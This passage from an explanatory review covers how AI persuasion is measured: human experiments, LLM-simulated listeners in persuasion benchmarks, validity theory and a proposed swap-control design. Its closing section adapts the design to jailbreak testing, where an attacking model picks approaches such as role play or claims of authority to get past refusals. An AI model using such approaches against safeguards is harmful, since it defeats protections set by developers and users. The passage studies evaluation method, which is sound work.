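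Two other things limit how far the scores apply to real campaigns. The researchers paid their listeners, whose typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and a campaign might struggle to hold voters' attention for that long. The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 of the listeners from the attitude experiments to rate the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also offered listeners from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

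## Simulated listeners in persuasion benchmarks

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and hearing one argument can change how a person responds to the next. Many persuasion benchmarks therefore use a language model as the listener. Researchers can reset the model to the same opening view before each argument, which would help them test whether a persuader picks the right argument. But this works only if the model responds to arguments much as people do.

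### How the loop works

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can persuade commuters to cycle to work. The researchers write a persona, say Dana, who lives six kilometres from her office, once arrived at a meeting soaked, and starts out preferring to drive. The model being tested is given the topic and the goal but not the persona. It writes a message, and a second model replies as Dana. After each reply, a judge, usually also a language model, decides whether Dana has agreed. The conversation ends when she agrees or after a fixed number of rounds, and the score is the share of personas who agreed.

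This loop gives the persuader several tries. If the model playing Dana agrees 20% of the time in each round, whatever it reads, the chance that it agrees within seven rounds is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. A persuader that sent the same stock argument seven times and one that asked about her commute and offered to lend her a raincoat would both score about 79%.

In *Persuasion Should Be Double-Blind*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the listener may also act on the persuader's plans when one model writes both sides of a conversation. In their example, a listener who likes popular attractions suddenly complains about crowds because the persuader plans to recommend quieter places. Their dataset, CToMPersu, uses separate models for the two roles, and the persuader can't see the listener's beliefs and desires. This prevents most leaks between the roles, but it doesn't make the listener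 harder to persuade.

### How A Thousand Faces builds its listeners

*A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) starts from the observation that two people can share a belief and a desire but need different arguments. For example, two people both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, so a better tent might persuade him. The other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking, and only an offer to share the work would help.

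The benchmark has 1,000 personas, five for each of 200 topics. For each topic, language models collected fact-checks, official announcements and news about a disputed claim, then wrote five personas who are wrong about it for different reasons. Each persona includes the person's circumstances, experiences, trusted sources, reasons for the belief, and what might change their mind. A separate model reviewed each set.

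One persona, Troy, owns a small telescope and knows that objects stay warm after their heat source weakens. He therefore thinks recent warming is a delayed effect of the sun. When a persuader told him that trends in solar output don't match the warming, he replied that a delay would explain the mismatch. He changed his mind when he learned that the upper atmosphere had cooled while the surface warmed, which a delay can't explain. The same model accepted the first argument when it wasn't given Troy's background.

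Zhuang and colleagues compared their benchmark with CToMPersu, DailyPersuasion (everyday persuasion) and INSPIRED (film recommendations). DeepSeek wrote all the persuasive messages. The simplest method told the model to persuade the listener. The strongest method also estimated the listener's support after every reply and used the estimate to write the next message. Conversations lasted up to seven rounds, and the same model played both listener and judge, in separate calls. The table shows success rates.

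| Benchmark | Simplest method, DeepSeek as listener | Strongest method, DeepSeek as listener | Strongest method, GPT-5 nano as listener | Strongest method, Qwen3.6 as listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CToMPersu | 80.0% | 91.8% | 89.4% | 80.6% |
| DailyPersuasion | 78.1% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| INSPIRED | 99.3% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| A Thousand Faces | 19.5% | 37.4% | 48.9% | 10.0% |

With DeepSeek as the listener, the strongest method succeeded 37.43% of the time on A Thousand Faces and 89% to 100% of the time on the other three benchmarks. The simplest method succeeded with at least 78% of the DeepSeek listeners on those three, so a better choice of argument can raise the score only a little. It can hardly raise the score at all on INSPIRED, where the listener has no personal profile and only has to agree to watch a trailer.

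### Why a harder listener is not automatically a better one

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop hires an actor to play customers in a sales test. If the actor buys from everyone, the salesperson with one line and her more attentive colleague both score 100%. If the owner tells the actor to refuse four times out of five, whatever the salesperson says, both score 20%. This makes the test much harder but no better at telling them apart. The test improves only if the actor refuses for the same reasons as real customers.

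Some of the difficulty of A Thousand Faces probably comes from its rules. It instructs its listeners to scrutinise challenges using their strongest existing reasons, and not to treat agreement on one point as agreement on the whole. Listeners in the other benchmarks get a milder instruction that allows resistance, and can see the persuader's goal. The judge in A Thousand Faces also differs from the others in requiring explicit acceptance with no unmet condition, and for some goals the listener must also promise to correct the false claim in future. One persona agreed to mention a broadcaster's denial whenever she told a story about the broadcaster, but still suspected the story was true, and the judge recorded a rejection.

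Zhuang and colleagues tested the effect of the personas separately from these rules. They gave 100 listeners either a full background or only a name, a role and an opening view, and kept the other instructions the same. Listeners with full backgrounds used 4.10 of their personal reasons on average, against 2.09 for the others, and 85% of what they said about themselves matched their persona, against 63%. So the backgrounds do influence the conversation, but the experiment didn't measure how often the listeners were persuaded, and we don't know how much the backgrounds add to the benchmark's difficulty.

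The same persona also behaves differently depending on which model plays it. In another experiment, three models each answered the same 3,000 messages three times in character. GPT-5 nano accepted the persuader's claim in 263 of its 9,000 replies, and DeepSeek did so in 795. Both accepted in only 53 of the matched cases, compared with about 23 expected by chance. Agreement between pairs of models (kappa) was 0.06 to 0.16. These figures are imprecise because acceptance was rare, but they suggest that whether an argument persuades "Troy" depends heavily on the model playing him.

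Even with one model, outcomes vary between runs. When DeepSeek played the listener and faced the strongest method three times, 55.5% of personas accepted in some runs and not in others. If every persona had the same 37.43% chance of accepting each time, about 70% would have had mixed results. The personas therefore differ in how easy they are to persuade, but a single conversation is weak evidence about any one of them.

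Three graduate students, who didn't know which benchmark each conversation came from, rated 400 conversations from A Thousand Faces and CToMPersu. They found the listeners' personal reasons easier to identify in A Thousand Faces (6.62 against 5.91 on a seven-point scale). Zhuang and colleagues also used a language model to compare simulated listeners with people in recorded conversations about donating. It rated the listeners from A Thousand Faces as closer to people in how openly they described their thoughts. These results suggest that the listeners sound more like individuals, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't test whether the same arguments would persuade people with similar histories.

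### Model and human verdicts on the same arguments

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) made a more direct comparison using the Reddit forum Change My View. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, where one reply in each pair had won a delta for changing the poster's mind. Eight models were told that they had written the post, then read each reply separately and had to decide whether it had changed their view.

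The models disagreed with the posters in 41.1% to 46.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters most (kappa 0.178) and GPT-4o-mini least (0.079). Pairs of models agreed with each other more (kappa 0.190 to 0.548). Similar results across several simulated listeners in a persuasion benchmark may therefore show only that the models share the same tendencies.

Models with similar error rates made opposite kinds of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, although the posters had accepted exactly half. The wording of the task mattered as much. When Chen, Chen and Li asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, instead of playing the poster, it accepted about 20%. A persuader's score could fall from 80% to 20% without any change in its arguments.

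A language model also labelled each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility (the speaker's experience or expert sources). Posters and models differed most on replies that appealed only to emotion, which persuaded 41.7% of posters but 24.3% of models on average. Only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Models were more easily persuaded when a reply added credibility to other appeals. Replies that combined all three appeals, about 15% of the total, persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models.

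Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that weren't in the original post, but models were less likely to. Confident wording helped with posters but had no clear effect on models. Longer replies did better with both. A persuader trained against these models might learn to cite credentials and reuse the listener's words, and so score well with techniques that work less well on people.

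The comparison has limits. The models knew nothing about the poster beyond the post, so a detailed persona might have improved their verdicts. A poster may also have been persuaded later in the discussion by a reply that won no delta at first. The study doesn't measure how well another person would have guessed the posters' verdicts, either. Some of the disagreement may arise because anyone's reaction to a single argument is hard to predict, rather than because of something specific to models.

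### Persuasion as a game of information

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its benchmark on Bayesian persuasion, a game-theoretic theory from a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The theory describes how much a sender can influence a rational receiver just by choosing which information to reveal. Zhuang and colleagues later adapted Cheng and You's method as the strongest persuader in *A Thousand Faces*.

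Suppose a dealer has 100 used bicycles, of which 30 are sound. A buyer can't tell them apart and buys a bicycle only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. If the dealer reveals nothing, she buys none, and if he reveals everything, she buys 30. But he could hire a mechanic to put a sticker on all 30 sound bicycles and on 30 of the faulty ones, and tell her that this is the rule. A bicycle with a sticker is then 50% likely to be sound, so she buys 60. The dealer has doubled his sales without lying, by revealing only part of what he knows. He can't push her beliefs up for free, because they must average out to her starting belief:

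0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

In the benchmark, the sender is a language model that argues for a claim, and the receiver is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model told to update its beliefs rationally. The claims come from four collections of debates and arguments. The receiver rates its support for each claim from 1 to 7, and the persuasion gain is the change in this rating. DeepSeek-R1, the most successful sender, had a gain of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 over three, compared with 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o.

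The game differs from the theory in ways that affect how to interpret these gains. In the theory, the dealer commits to a rule that the buyer knows, whereas the sender in the benchmark simply argues, and most of the claims are opinions with no agreed answer. The receiver is told that the sender uses information objectively, but nothing in the game checks this. In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1 supported its claim with precise figures and a named university study, and the receiver, which couldn't look them up, became more favourable. A sender can therefore gain by sounding well informed, whether or not it has worked out what to reveal.

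Cheng and You also found that larger models' messages varied more as the conversation went on, and took this as a sign that these models adapt what they disclose. But a persuader working through a list of stock arguments would also vary its messages, so the variation shows adaptation only if it depends on the receiver's replies.

In one round, the choice of receiver had a larger effect than the choice of sender. DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points against Llama, 0.71 against Qwen2.5-7B and 1.48 against Mistral-7B, while the seven senders tested against Llama gained between 0.01 and 0.23. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.21 against Mistral, more than five times what DeepSeek-R1 gained against Llama. Mistral seems to move towards almost any argument, so a high score against it is weak evidence of skill. Over three rounds, the sender mattered more. Gains against Llama ranged from 0.23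 to 1.27 depending on the sender, and DeepSeek-R1's gains ranged from 1.06 to 1.81 depending on the receiver.

Cheng and You then trained the 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving Llama's rating. Over three rounds, its gain against Llama rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Its gain against Mistral, which it had never trained against, also rose, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. This suggests the model learned something more general than Llama's particular weaknesses. It could still have learned to exploit a weakness that small language models share, and only a test on people could rule that out.

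Forty-five participants in the study read conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama and judged whether Llama's changes of view were reasonable. They approved of the direction of the change 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third. However, their instructions said that becoming more supportive, becoming more opposed or not changing could all be reasonable, so high approval is unsurprising. The study did not measure whether the arguments changed the participants' own views. The results show that small models can seem like sensible listeners to a reader, but not that they predict how far people would change their views.

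### What would justify a simulated listener

A simulated listener doesn't have to match people in every respect to be useful. Different uses require different evidence.

A developer who wants to know which of several models is most persuasive needs simulated listeners to rank them as people do, even if the scores are too high or too low. In A Thousand Faces, the strongest method came first with all three listener models. It also came first in eight of the nine comparisons on the easier benchmarks, so finding the best method didn't require a listener that was harder to persuade. But one model wrote all the messages, and agreement between simulated listeners doesn't show that they agree with people. A better check would test the same persuaders on both simulated and human listeners, including persuaders whose order is already known from human experiments, such as members of the public and elite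 debaters.

Simulated listeners could rank persuaders correctly for reasons unrelated to technique. If long messages persuade both people and models, for example, a persuader that writes more will rank first with both. To test whether simulated listeners respond to each technique as people do, researchers could assign techniques at random and compare their effects on the two groups. In the large British experiment, instructing persuaders to offer facts worked best, and instructing them to appeal to moral values did worse than giving no advice on technique. A simulated listener should reproduce that pattern before anyone uses it to compare techniques.

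Testing whether a model chooses the right argument for a listener requires a closer match between personas and people, because the effects must also agree for each type of listener. In the camping example, researchers could recruit people who remember a leaking tent and people who remember doing all the work, then give half of each group the argument about the tent and the other half the argument about sharing the work. If the personas are valid, each argument should work best with the group the benchmark predicts.

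Developers who use simulated conversations to find a persuader's weaknesses need the persuader to fail with people for similar reasons. In MindGames, the rule-based listener exposed a weakness in how o3 gathers information, but o3 won far more of its HIDDEN games against people than against the program, so the program was a poor guide to how often o3 would persuade a person. Simulated listeners may also miss failures that matter with people, who can get bored, take offence or agree just to end the conversation. Researchers could sort unsuccessful conversations with people and with models by the objection that remained at the end, and check whether the same objections were common in both.

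A simulated listener that starts afresh for each conversation can't show whether a change of view would last. In the experiments that compared models with expert human persuaders, most of the models' effect on attitudes had disappeared five to ten months later.

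## How to test for choice of technique and validate the test

Whether the simulated listener, the catalogue, the judge and the number of tries are good enough depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from the score. It therefore helps to decide on the claim first, then design the test around the evidence that claim requires.

### From a score to a claim

Passing a driving test in a quiet town is good evidence that someone can drive there, and poor evidence that she can take a lorry over a mountain pass. The measurement theorist Michael Kane therefore treats validity as a property of the conclusion people draw from a score, not of the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply his approach to machine-learning benchmarks in four steps:

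1. State exactly what conclusion the score should support.
2. List the conditions under which the score would support it.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence, then go through the steps again.

They write the logic as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models, A for the assumptions and I for the inference. An ambitious inference usually contains several smaller ones. The table applies four of theirs to a persuasion test.

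| Inference | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same with other listeners from the same pool | The model has not trained on the test; the listeners are a random sample; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other topics, or if success meant a signature instead of a rating | Scores hold up across related tests and ways of scoring |
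| Conceptualisation | It is good at choosing techniques | The task captures what choosing means; the listeners cover the relevant types; the scoring rewards good choices |
| Decision | The developer should delay its release | The rule for deciding reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful side effects |

Each inference also relies on those above it. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's image of a bridge, in which one failing span may bring down the conclusion even if the others hold. The British experiment with 76,977 people gives very strong support to the first inference, but more participants would not show that a model chose its techniques well. The decision also needs its own support. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) notes that Kane separates support for an interpretation from support for acting on it. For example, a developer may know that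 a model persuades well but not know whether to delay its release.

Rebuilding a benchmark can narrow the claims its scores support. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept the same ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model classifies images better, but that claims about absolute error rates need much more caution.

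ImageNet's scoring rule was also flawed because it counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses, however bad the other four were. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a miniature schnauzer got full marks, while a model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer got none. A persuasion test that lets the persuader try one argument after another has the same flaw.

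Some benchmark makers limit their claims from the start. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as observed performance, not underlying competence. A persuasion benchmark could likewise present its score as only the share of its listeners who agreed.

### Four kinds of validity

Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity, which are really kinds of evidence for a conclusion. Four of them matter most for a test of choice:

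- **Content validity** is the extent to which the tasks cover all the important parts of what the test should measure. If every listener responds to evidence, the test leaves out the cases where evidence is the wrong choice.
- **Convergent validity** means that scores go together with scores on other tests of the same thing. Models that choose techniques well should also do well in MindGames, where the persuader has to find out what the listener knows and wants.
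- **Discriminant validity** means that scores go together less with tests of other things. If a test of choice ranks models exactly as a test of general knowledge does, it has probably measured general knowledge.
- **Predictive validity** means that scores forecast later results. A model that scores higher should, for example, raise more money from new people next month.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that researchers write down how a property should relate to other measurable things before they trust a test of it. They called this set of predictions a nomological network, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) makes one a requirement for capability benchmarks. For choice of technique, the network might contain the predictions that a persuader who chooses well will gain from learning about the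 listener, lose from being misinformed, and gain little from writing more. A persuader with one familiar line should be unaffected by information about the listener, whether true or false, but might also gain little from writing more.

Few benchmarks come with this kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, which is the minimum for convergent validity. The papers included a human baseline in 32.4% of cases, a comparison with a more realistic setting in 31.2%, and a statistical test or estimate of uncertainty in 16.0%.

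The earlier figure of 53.4% for papers with some evidence of construct validity is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate, since agreement beyond chance was 0.524 when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers. The review covers only papers from leading conferences up to 2024.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% reduced safety to a pass rate, and 68% used only one message and one reply. A single exchange can't show whether a persuader asks questions before arguing. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

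Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, several of which apply directly to a test of technique. They want benchmark makers to state which risks a test leaves out, record the exact versions of models, prompts and judges, report results as observed rates instead of probabilities, and revise tests with the people affected. Without these steps, others could not repeat the test or know what it covered, but the steps would not show that a model chose a technique.

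### Separating a capability from general strength

Convergent and discriminant validity both depend on correlations between scores. For example, if two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more with each other than with a history quiz, their scores are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Something more general, such as model size, could explain all three scores (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, master's thesis).

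Factor analysis looks for a few hidden abilities that could account for many scores:

score on a task = sum of (how much the task depends on an ability × the model's level of that ability) + error

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which cover topics such as logic, dates and sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64. In a standard factor model, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common, and models with more parameters had more of it. Kearns concluded that this ability was mostly a proxy for size.

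Kearns's own version included model size explicitly and replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, like those of item response theory. The dominant factor then split into three main ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Kearns credits the inclusion of size with showing that the dominant factor was illusory. But a version with the S-shaped curves and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curves probably caused most of it. All three factors still rose with size.

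The new model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis, with an average error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

The thesis is therefore more useful as a warning than as a finished method. A correlation of 0.6 between two persuasion benchmarks' model rankings would be weak evidence of convergent validity, because it is slightly below the average for two arbitrary tasks in Kearns's data. Even after he removed the effect of size, the average was 0.48. Researchers would have to show that persuasion tests correlate more with each other than with tasks unrelated to persuasion.

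The data included no persuasion or safety benchmarks, so this work doesn't show whether persuasion would form a separate factor. Factor analysis also needs scores from many models, and even the largest persuasion experiment on people tested only 19 models. It is more practical to vary what one model knows about the listener.

### Four techniques and four listeners

Suppose a town wants residents to book a free home energy check, and researchers want to know whether a model chooses its technique to suit each resident. Evidence suits residents who want figures, social proof suits those who do what their neighbours do, an appeal to authority suits those who trust experts, and help with planning suits those who would book if they knew how to fit the visit into their week. Each technique persuades 60% of the residents it suits and 20% of the others. All the numbers in this design are invented.

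In a balanced set, with equal numbers of each type, a persuader who always offers evidence scores

(60% + 20% + 20% + 20%) / 4 = 30%

A persuader who picks one of the four techniques at random also scores 30%, while one who always matches the technique to the resident scores 60%. But if the researchers had recruited only residents who want figures, the persuader with one technique would also have scored 60%. Recruiting more residents of that type would not have distinguished this persuader from the one who matches techniques to residents.

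Real persuaders will fall somewhere in between. If a persuader picks the fitting technique in a share *q* of conversations, the score is

score = 0.2 + 0.4 × q

A model that scores 42% has therefore picked the fitting technique 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a persuader who guesses. This conversion works only if the model carries out each technique as well as the researchers assumed. To check, they can tell the model which technique to use with each resident and see whether it reaches 60%. If it reaches only 45%, some of its low score comes from poor writing rather than poor choice of technique.

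The design also assumes that different techniques work best on different types of people. Researchers would have to establish this first, by assigning techniques at random to a separate group of residents of each type. If evidence persuaded 60% of every type and no other technique did better, always offering evidence would be the right choice, and the test couldn't measure how well a model chooses between techniques.

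Such differences between listeners may be hard to find. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that political messages tend to sway different groups in broadly similar ways. Results for personality are mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that product advertisements worked better when adapted to people's openness to experience, but not when adapted to their neuroticism. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that advertisements matched to personality remained more persuasive even when people were warned. A test of choice should probably group listeners by what they want or value, and keep only the groups for which the first experiment shows a clear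 difference.

A balanced set is good for detecting choice of technique but poor for estimating its effect in a real town. If 70% of residents want figures and the other types make up 10% each, always offering evidence would persuade 48% of residents, and matching the technique to each resident would persuade 60%. The gain from matching would then be 12 percentage points, compared with 30 in the balanced set.

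Yu and colleagues recommend a similar correction for refusal tests. They multiply the share of each type of harmful request that a model answers by how common that type is. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real chats, so the model would answer them about six times as often.

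### The swap control

A high score on the balanced set shows that a persuader succeeded with every type of resident, but it could have done so without choosing a technique to suit each one. For a swap control, the researchers take the messages a persuader wrote for one resident and send them to a resident of another type. They arrange the swaps so that each type still receives an equal share of the messages. The messages stay the same, so their length, style and confidence can't explain a change in the score.

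| Persuader | Only residents who want figures | Balanced set | Balanced set, messages swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers evidence | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Picks a technique at random | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Matches the technique to the resident | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Uses all four techniques at once | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The matching persuader falls to 20% after the swap, below random choice, because every message goes to somebody it doesn't suit. The last row assumes that residents ignore techniques that don't suit them. The persuader in that row scores the same as the matching persuader on the balanced set, and their scores differ only after the swap. A model that picks the fitting technique 55% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the other techniques, would fall from 42% to 26%.

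Hackenburg and Margetts used a control of this kind in an experiment on people. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four American policy issues. Some readers received a message tailored to their own age, party and other attributes, some received one tailored to false attributes, and others received the best message GPT-4 could write for a general audience. Compared with a control group, the correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points, the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12 and the general ones by 6.20. The difference between correct and false tailoring could be due to chance (*p* = 0.152).

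The results on support for NATO show why the test needs a general message. That message moved readers by 8.37 points, compared with 5.62 for correct tailoring and 0.96 for false tailoring. Tailoring therefore did worse than not tailoring, but without the general message it would have looked successful, because correct tailoring beat false tailoring (*p* < 0.001). A drop after a swap shows that a message was specific to its reader, but the matched messages must also beat the best message written for everyone to show that this helped.

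Hackenburg and Margetts tested only GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and used one prompt. Teeny and Matz objected that the messages were barely personalised and that demographic traits were too simple. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that the personalisation was slight and say they never concluded that AI can't improve it. They defend the traits as ones actually available to campaigns. Readers' judgements fit the criticism about personalisation. People who got correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the general ones to think the message would appeal to someone somewhat like them.

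A swap can also produce a drop that has nothing to do with technique. A message that mentions the listener's draughty Victorian windows will puzzle somebody in a new flat. To avoid this, researchers can ask the persuader to leave out personal details, or have it name a technique and let a second writer produce the message. Swaps are also awkward in conversations, where most messages answer something the listener has just said. Giving the persuader a false description of the listener at the start is easier, but a good persuader will notice the mistake and recover, so a small drop would be ambiguous.

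Even a large, clean drop doesn't show how the persuader knew which technique to choose. A model may have read many sales manuals that recommend social proof for people who follow their neighbours. Its choice depends on the listener, but it may be recalling a familiar pairing of listener and technique.

### Techniques that exist only in the prompt

Researchers can test whether a model can use a pairing it has never seen by inventing one. For example, the prompt could define a "lantern" message as one that names a drawback before any benefit. It could also include the rule that lantern messages work on listeners who are in a hurry, and similar rules for three other made-up techniques. The listener is a program that follows these rules, with the same 60% and 20% as before. In half of the games, the researchers rearrange the rules so that lantern messages work instead on listeners who have been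 let down before.

A model that applies the stated rules scores 60% in both halves. Suppose another model ignores the rules and relies on its general knowledge of sales, which happens to agree with them in one half but contradicts all of them in the rearranged half. It scores 60% and 20%, or 40% on average. Without the rearranged half, both models would score 60%.

This control rules out familiar pairings as the explanation for success, but it also requires the model to read and follow unusual instructions. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such side skills separately. Before the games, researchers could ask the model to state which technique suits which listener and to write a lantern message on request. A model that can do both but sends the wrong message in a game has failed at choosing. If it can't write a lantern message at all, its game results mostly reflect something other than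 its choice of technique.

The program also has to recognise lantern messages, and any errors in doing so will lower every persuader's score. The rules should change with each run, for the same reason that refusal tests need unpublished prompts. Because the rules are arbitrary, success with them doesn't show whether the model's choices would persuade people. A model that passes both this test and the one with real residents has shown that it can use a new rule and that its choices work on people, but not that it would discover a new rule by itself.

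### When the usual technique is wrong or unnecessary

The four types of resident so far all need some persuasion. Suppose the researchers add a fifth type, who already wants an energy check and books 80% of the time if just sent the link. Using any of the four techniques puts some of these residents off, so only 50% book. With equal numbers of all five types, a persuader who always offers evidence scores 34%. One who picks the best of the four techniques for each resident scores 58%, and one who also knows when to just send the link scores 64%.

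The difference between 58% and 64% measures something that current tests would almost never detect. Poungpeth and colleagues found techniques in nearly every turn by the models. If that partly reflects a habit, a model could choose well among techniques and still be unable to leave them out. The labels for these techniques can also cover ordinary explanation, so the test should compare a plain link with a persuasive message instead of relying on labels.

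Cases in which a model's usual technique is wrong matter for a similar reason. To create them, researchers can let the model persuade without advice, see which technique it uses most, and recruit extra listeners with whom that technique fails. If the model usually offers evidence, it would score 20% on a set made up only of the other three original types unless it changed its approach, while perfect matching would still score 60%. This test is stricter than a balanced set but works only for the model it was built around. To compare several models, researchers also need a common set of listeners.

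### Limits on length and human baselines

The swap shows that the persuader using all four techniques at once did not choose between them. To test whether it can choose, researchers have to force a choice, for example by limiting it to one technique and 50 words per resident.

A limit on length doesn't help if the persuader can keep trying. With four messages, a persuader who tries each technique once would persuade

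1 − 0.4 × 0.8³ ≈ 80%

of residents, if the tries were independent, without choosing anything. Counting only the first attempt to persuade avoids this, although the persuader should be free to ask questions before it. Otherwise the limit would penalise exactly the behaviour the researchers hope to see. Tight limits also favour models that write well in few words, so researchers should compare each model with itself under the same limit, with and without information about the listener.

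A human baseline shows whether the task is possible. If experienced canvassers also score 30% on the balanced set, the types may be too hard to recognise, and a model's 30% would be weak evidence that it can't choose techniques. Canvassers need time to practise, because people can do badly at an unfamiliar game, as many did in MindGames, for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

A good human score doesn't validate the test for models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) warns that tests checked on one population of people can lose their validity outside it. Canvassers who score 55% probably recognised what the residents cared about, but a model might reach the same score by fitting all four techniques into 50 words. The researchers can run the swap on both the canvassers and the model and see whether both scores fall.

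Simple persuaders are equally important baselines. The hardest to beat is the one that always uses the best single technique, which researchers should identify with a separate group of listeners. If they pick it using the test listeners, luck will inflate its score and make the model look worse at choosing techniques than it is.

### How many conversations the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

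n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. Distinguishing perfect matching (60%) from a fixed technique (30%) takes about 40 conversations per condition. A model that scores 42% needs about 250, and one that scores 34%, which means it picks the fitting technique 35% of the time, needs about 2,100.

The swap control is more efficient because a swap lowers the score of a persuader who chooses techniques. The model that scores 42% falls to 26%, and about 135 conversations per condition are enough to detect that drop. A nonsignificant drop in a test with 30 conversations would therefore be very weak evidence that a model doesn't choose. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, but typically only in a disclaimer.

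These numbers are minimums. They assume that conversations are independent, so 250 conversations about the energy check would support a claim only about energy checks. To support a broader claim, researchers would also have to sample topics, and reserve some topics and listener types for a test that nobody uses while designing the rest. The invented differences are also larger than those researchers have found with people, so with real residents, the first experiment, which checks that the techniques work on different types of listener, will probably need more people than all the later steps combined.

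### The same design for jailbreaks

A jailbreak test varies the type of request instead of the type of listener. An attacking model gets one try per request and must choose among a few broad approaches, such as role play or a claim of authority. For the swap, the researchers apply the approach it chose for one type of request to a request of another type. If the success rate doesn't fall, the attacker's choice made no difference. The criterion for success and the number of tries must be the same in both conditions, as Chouldechova and colleagues require for any comparison of success rates.

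The first experiment may find no useful difference between approaches here either, since Maple and colleagues' three templates did no better together than independent tries would have. An automated judge could also bias the test. If it wrongly passes role-play replies more often for one type of request, an attacker that uses role play for that type will seem to have chosen well, and the swap will seem to confirm it. Researchers therefore need people to check the judge's verdicts for each combination of approach and request type.

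Researchers can run the experiment without harmful requests by telling a model to refuse something harmless, as the company in the earlier example did with finished homework answers, and testing the attacker against that rule. They could then check every answer for correctness and publish all the messages. The test would show whether the attacker chooses its approach to suit the request. The success rate would not carry over to refusals a model learned in training, because a rule it has only just been given may be easier to break.
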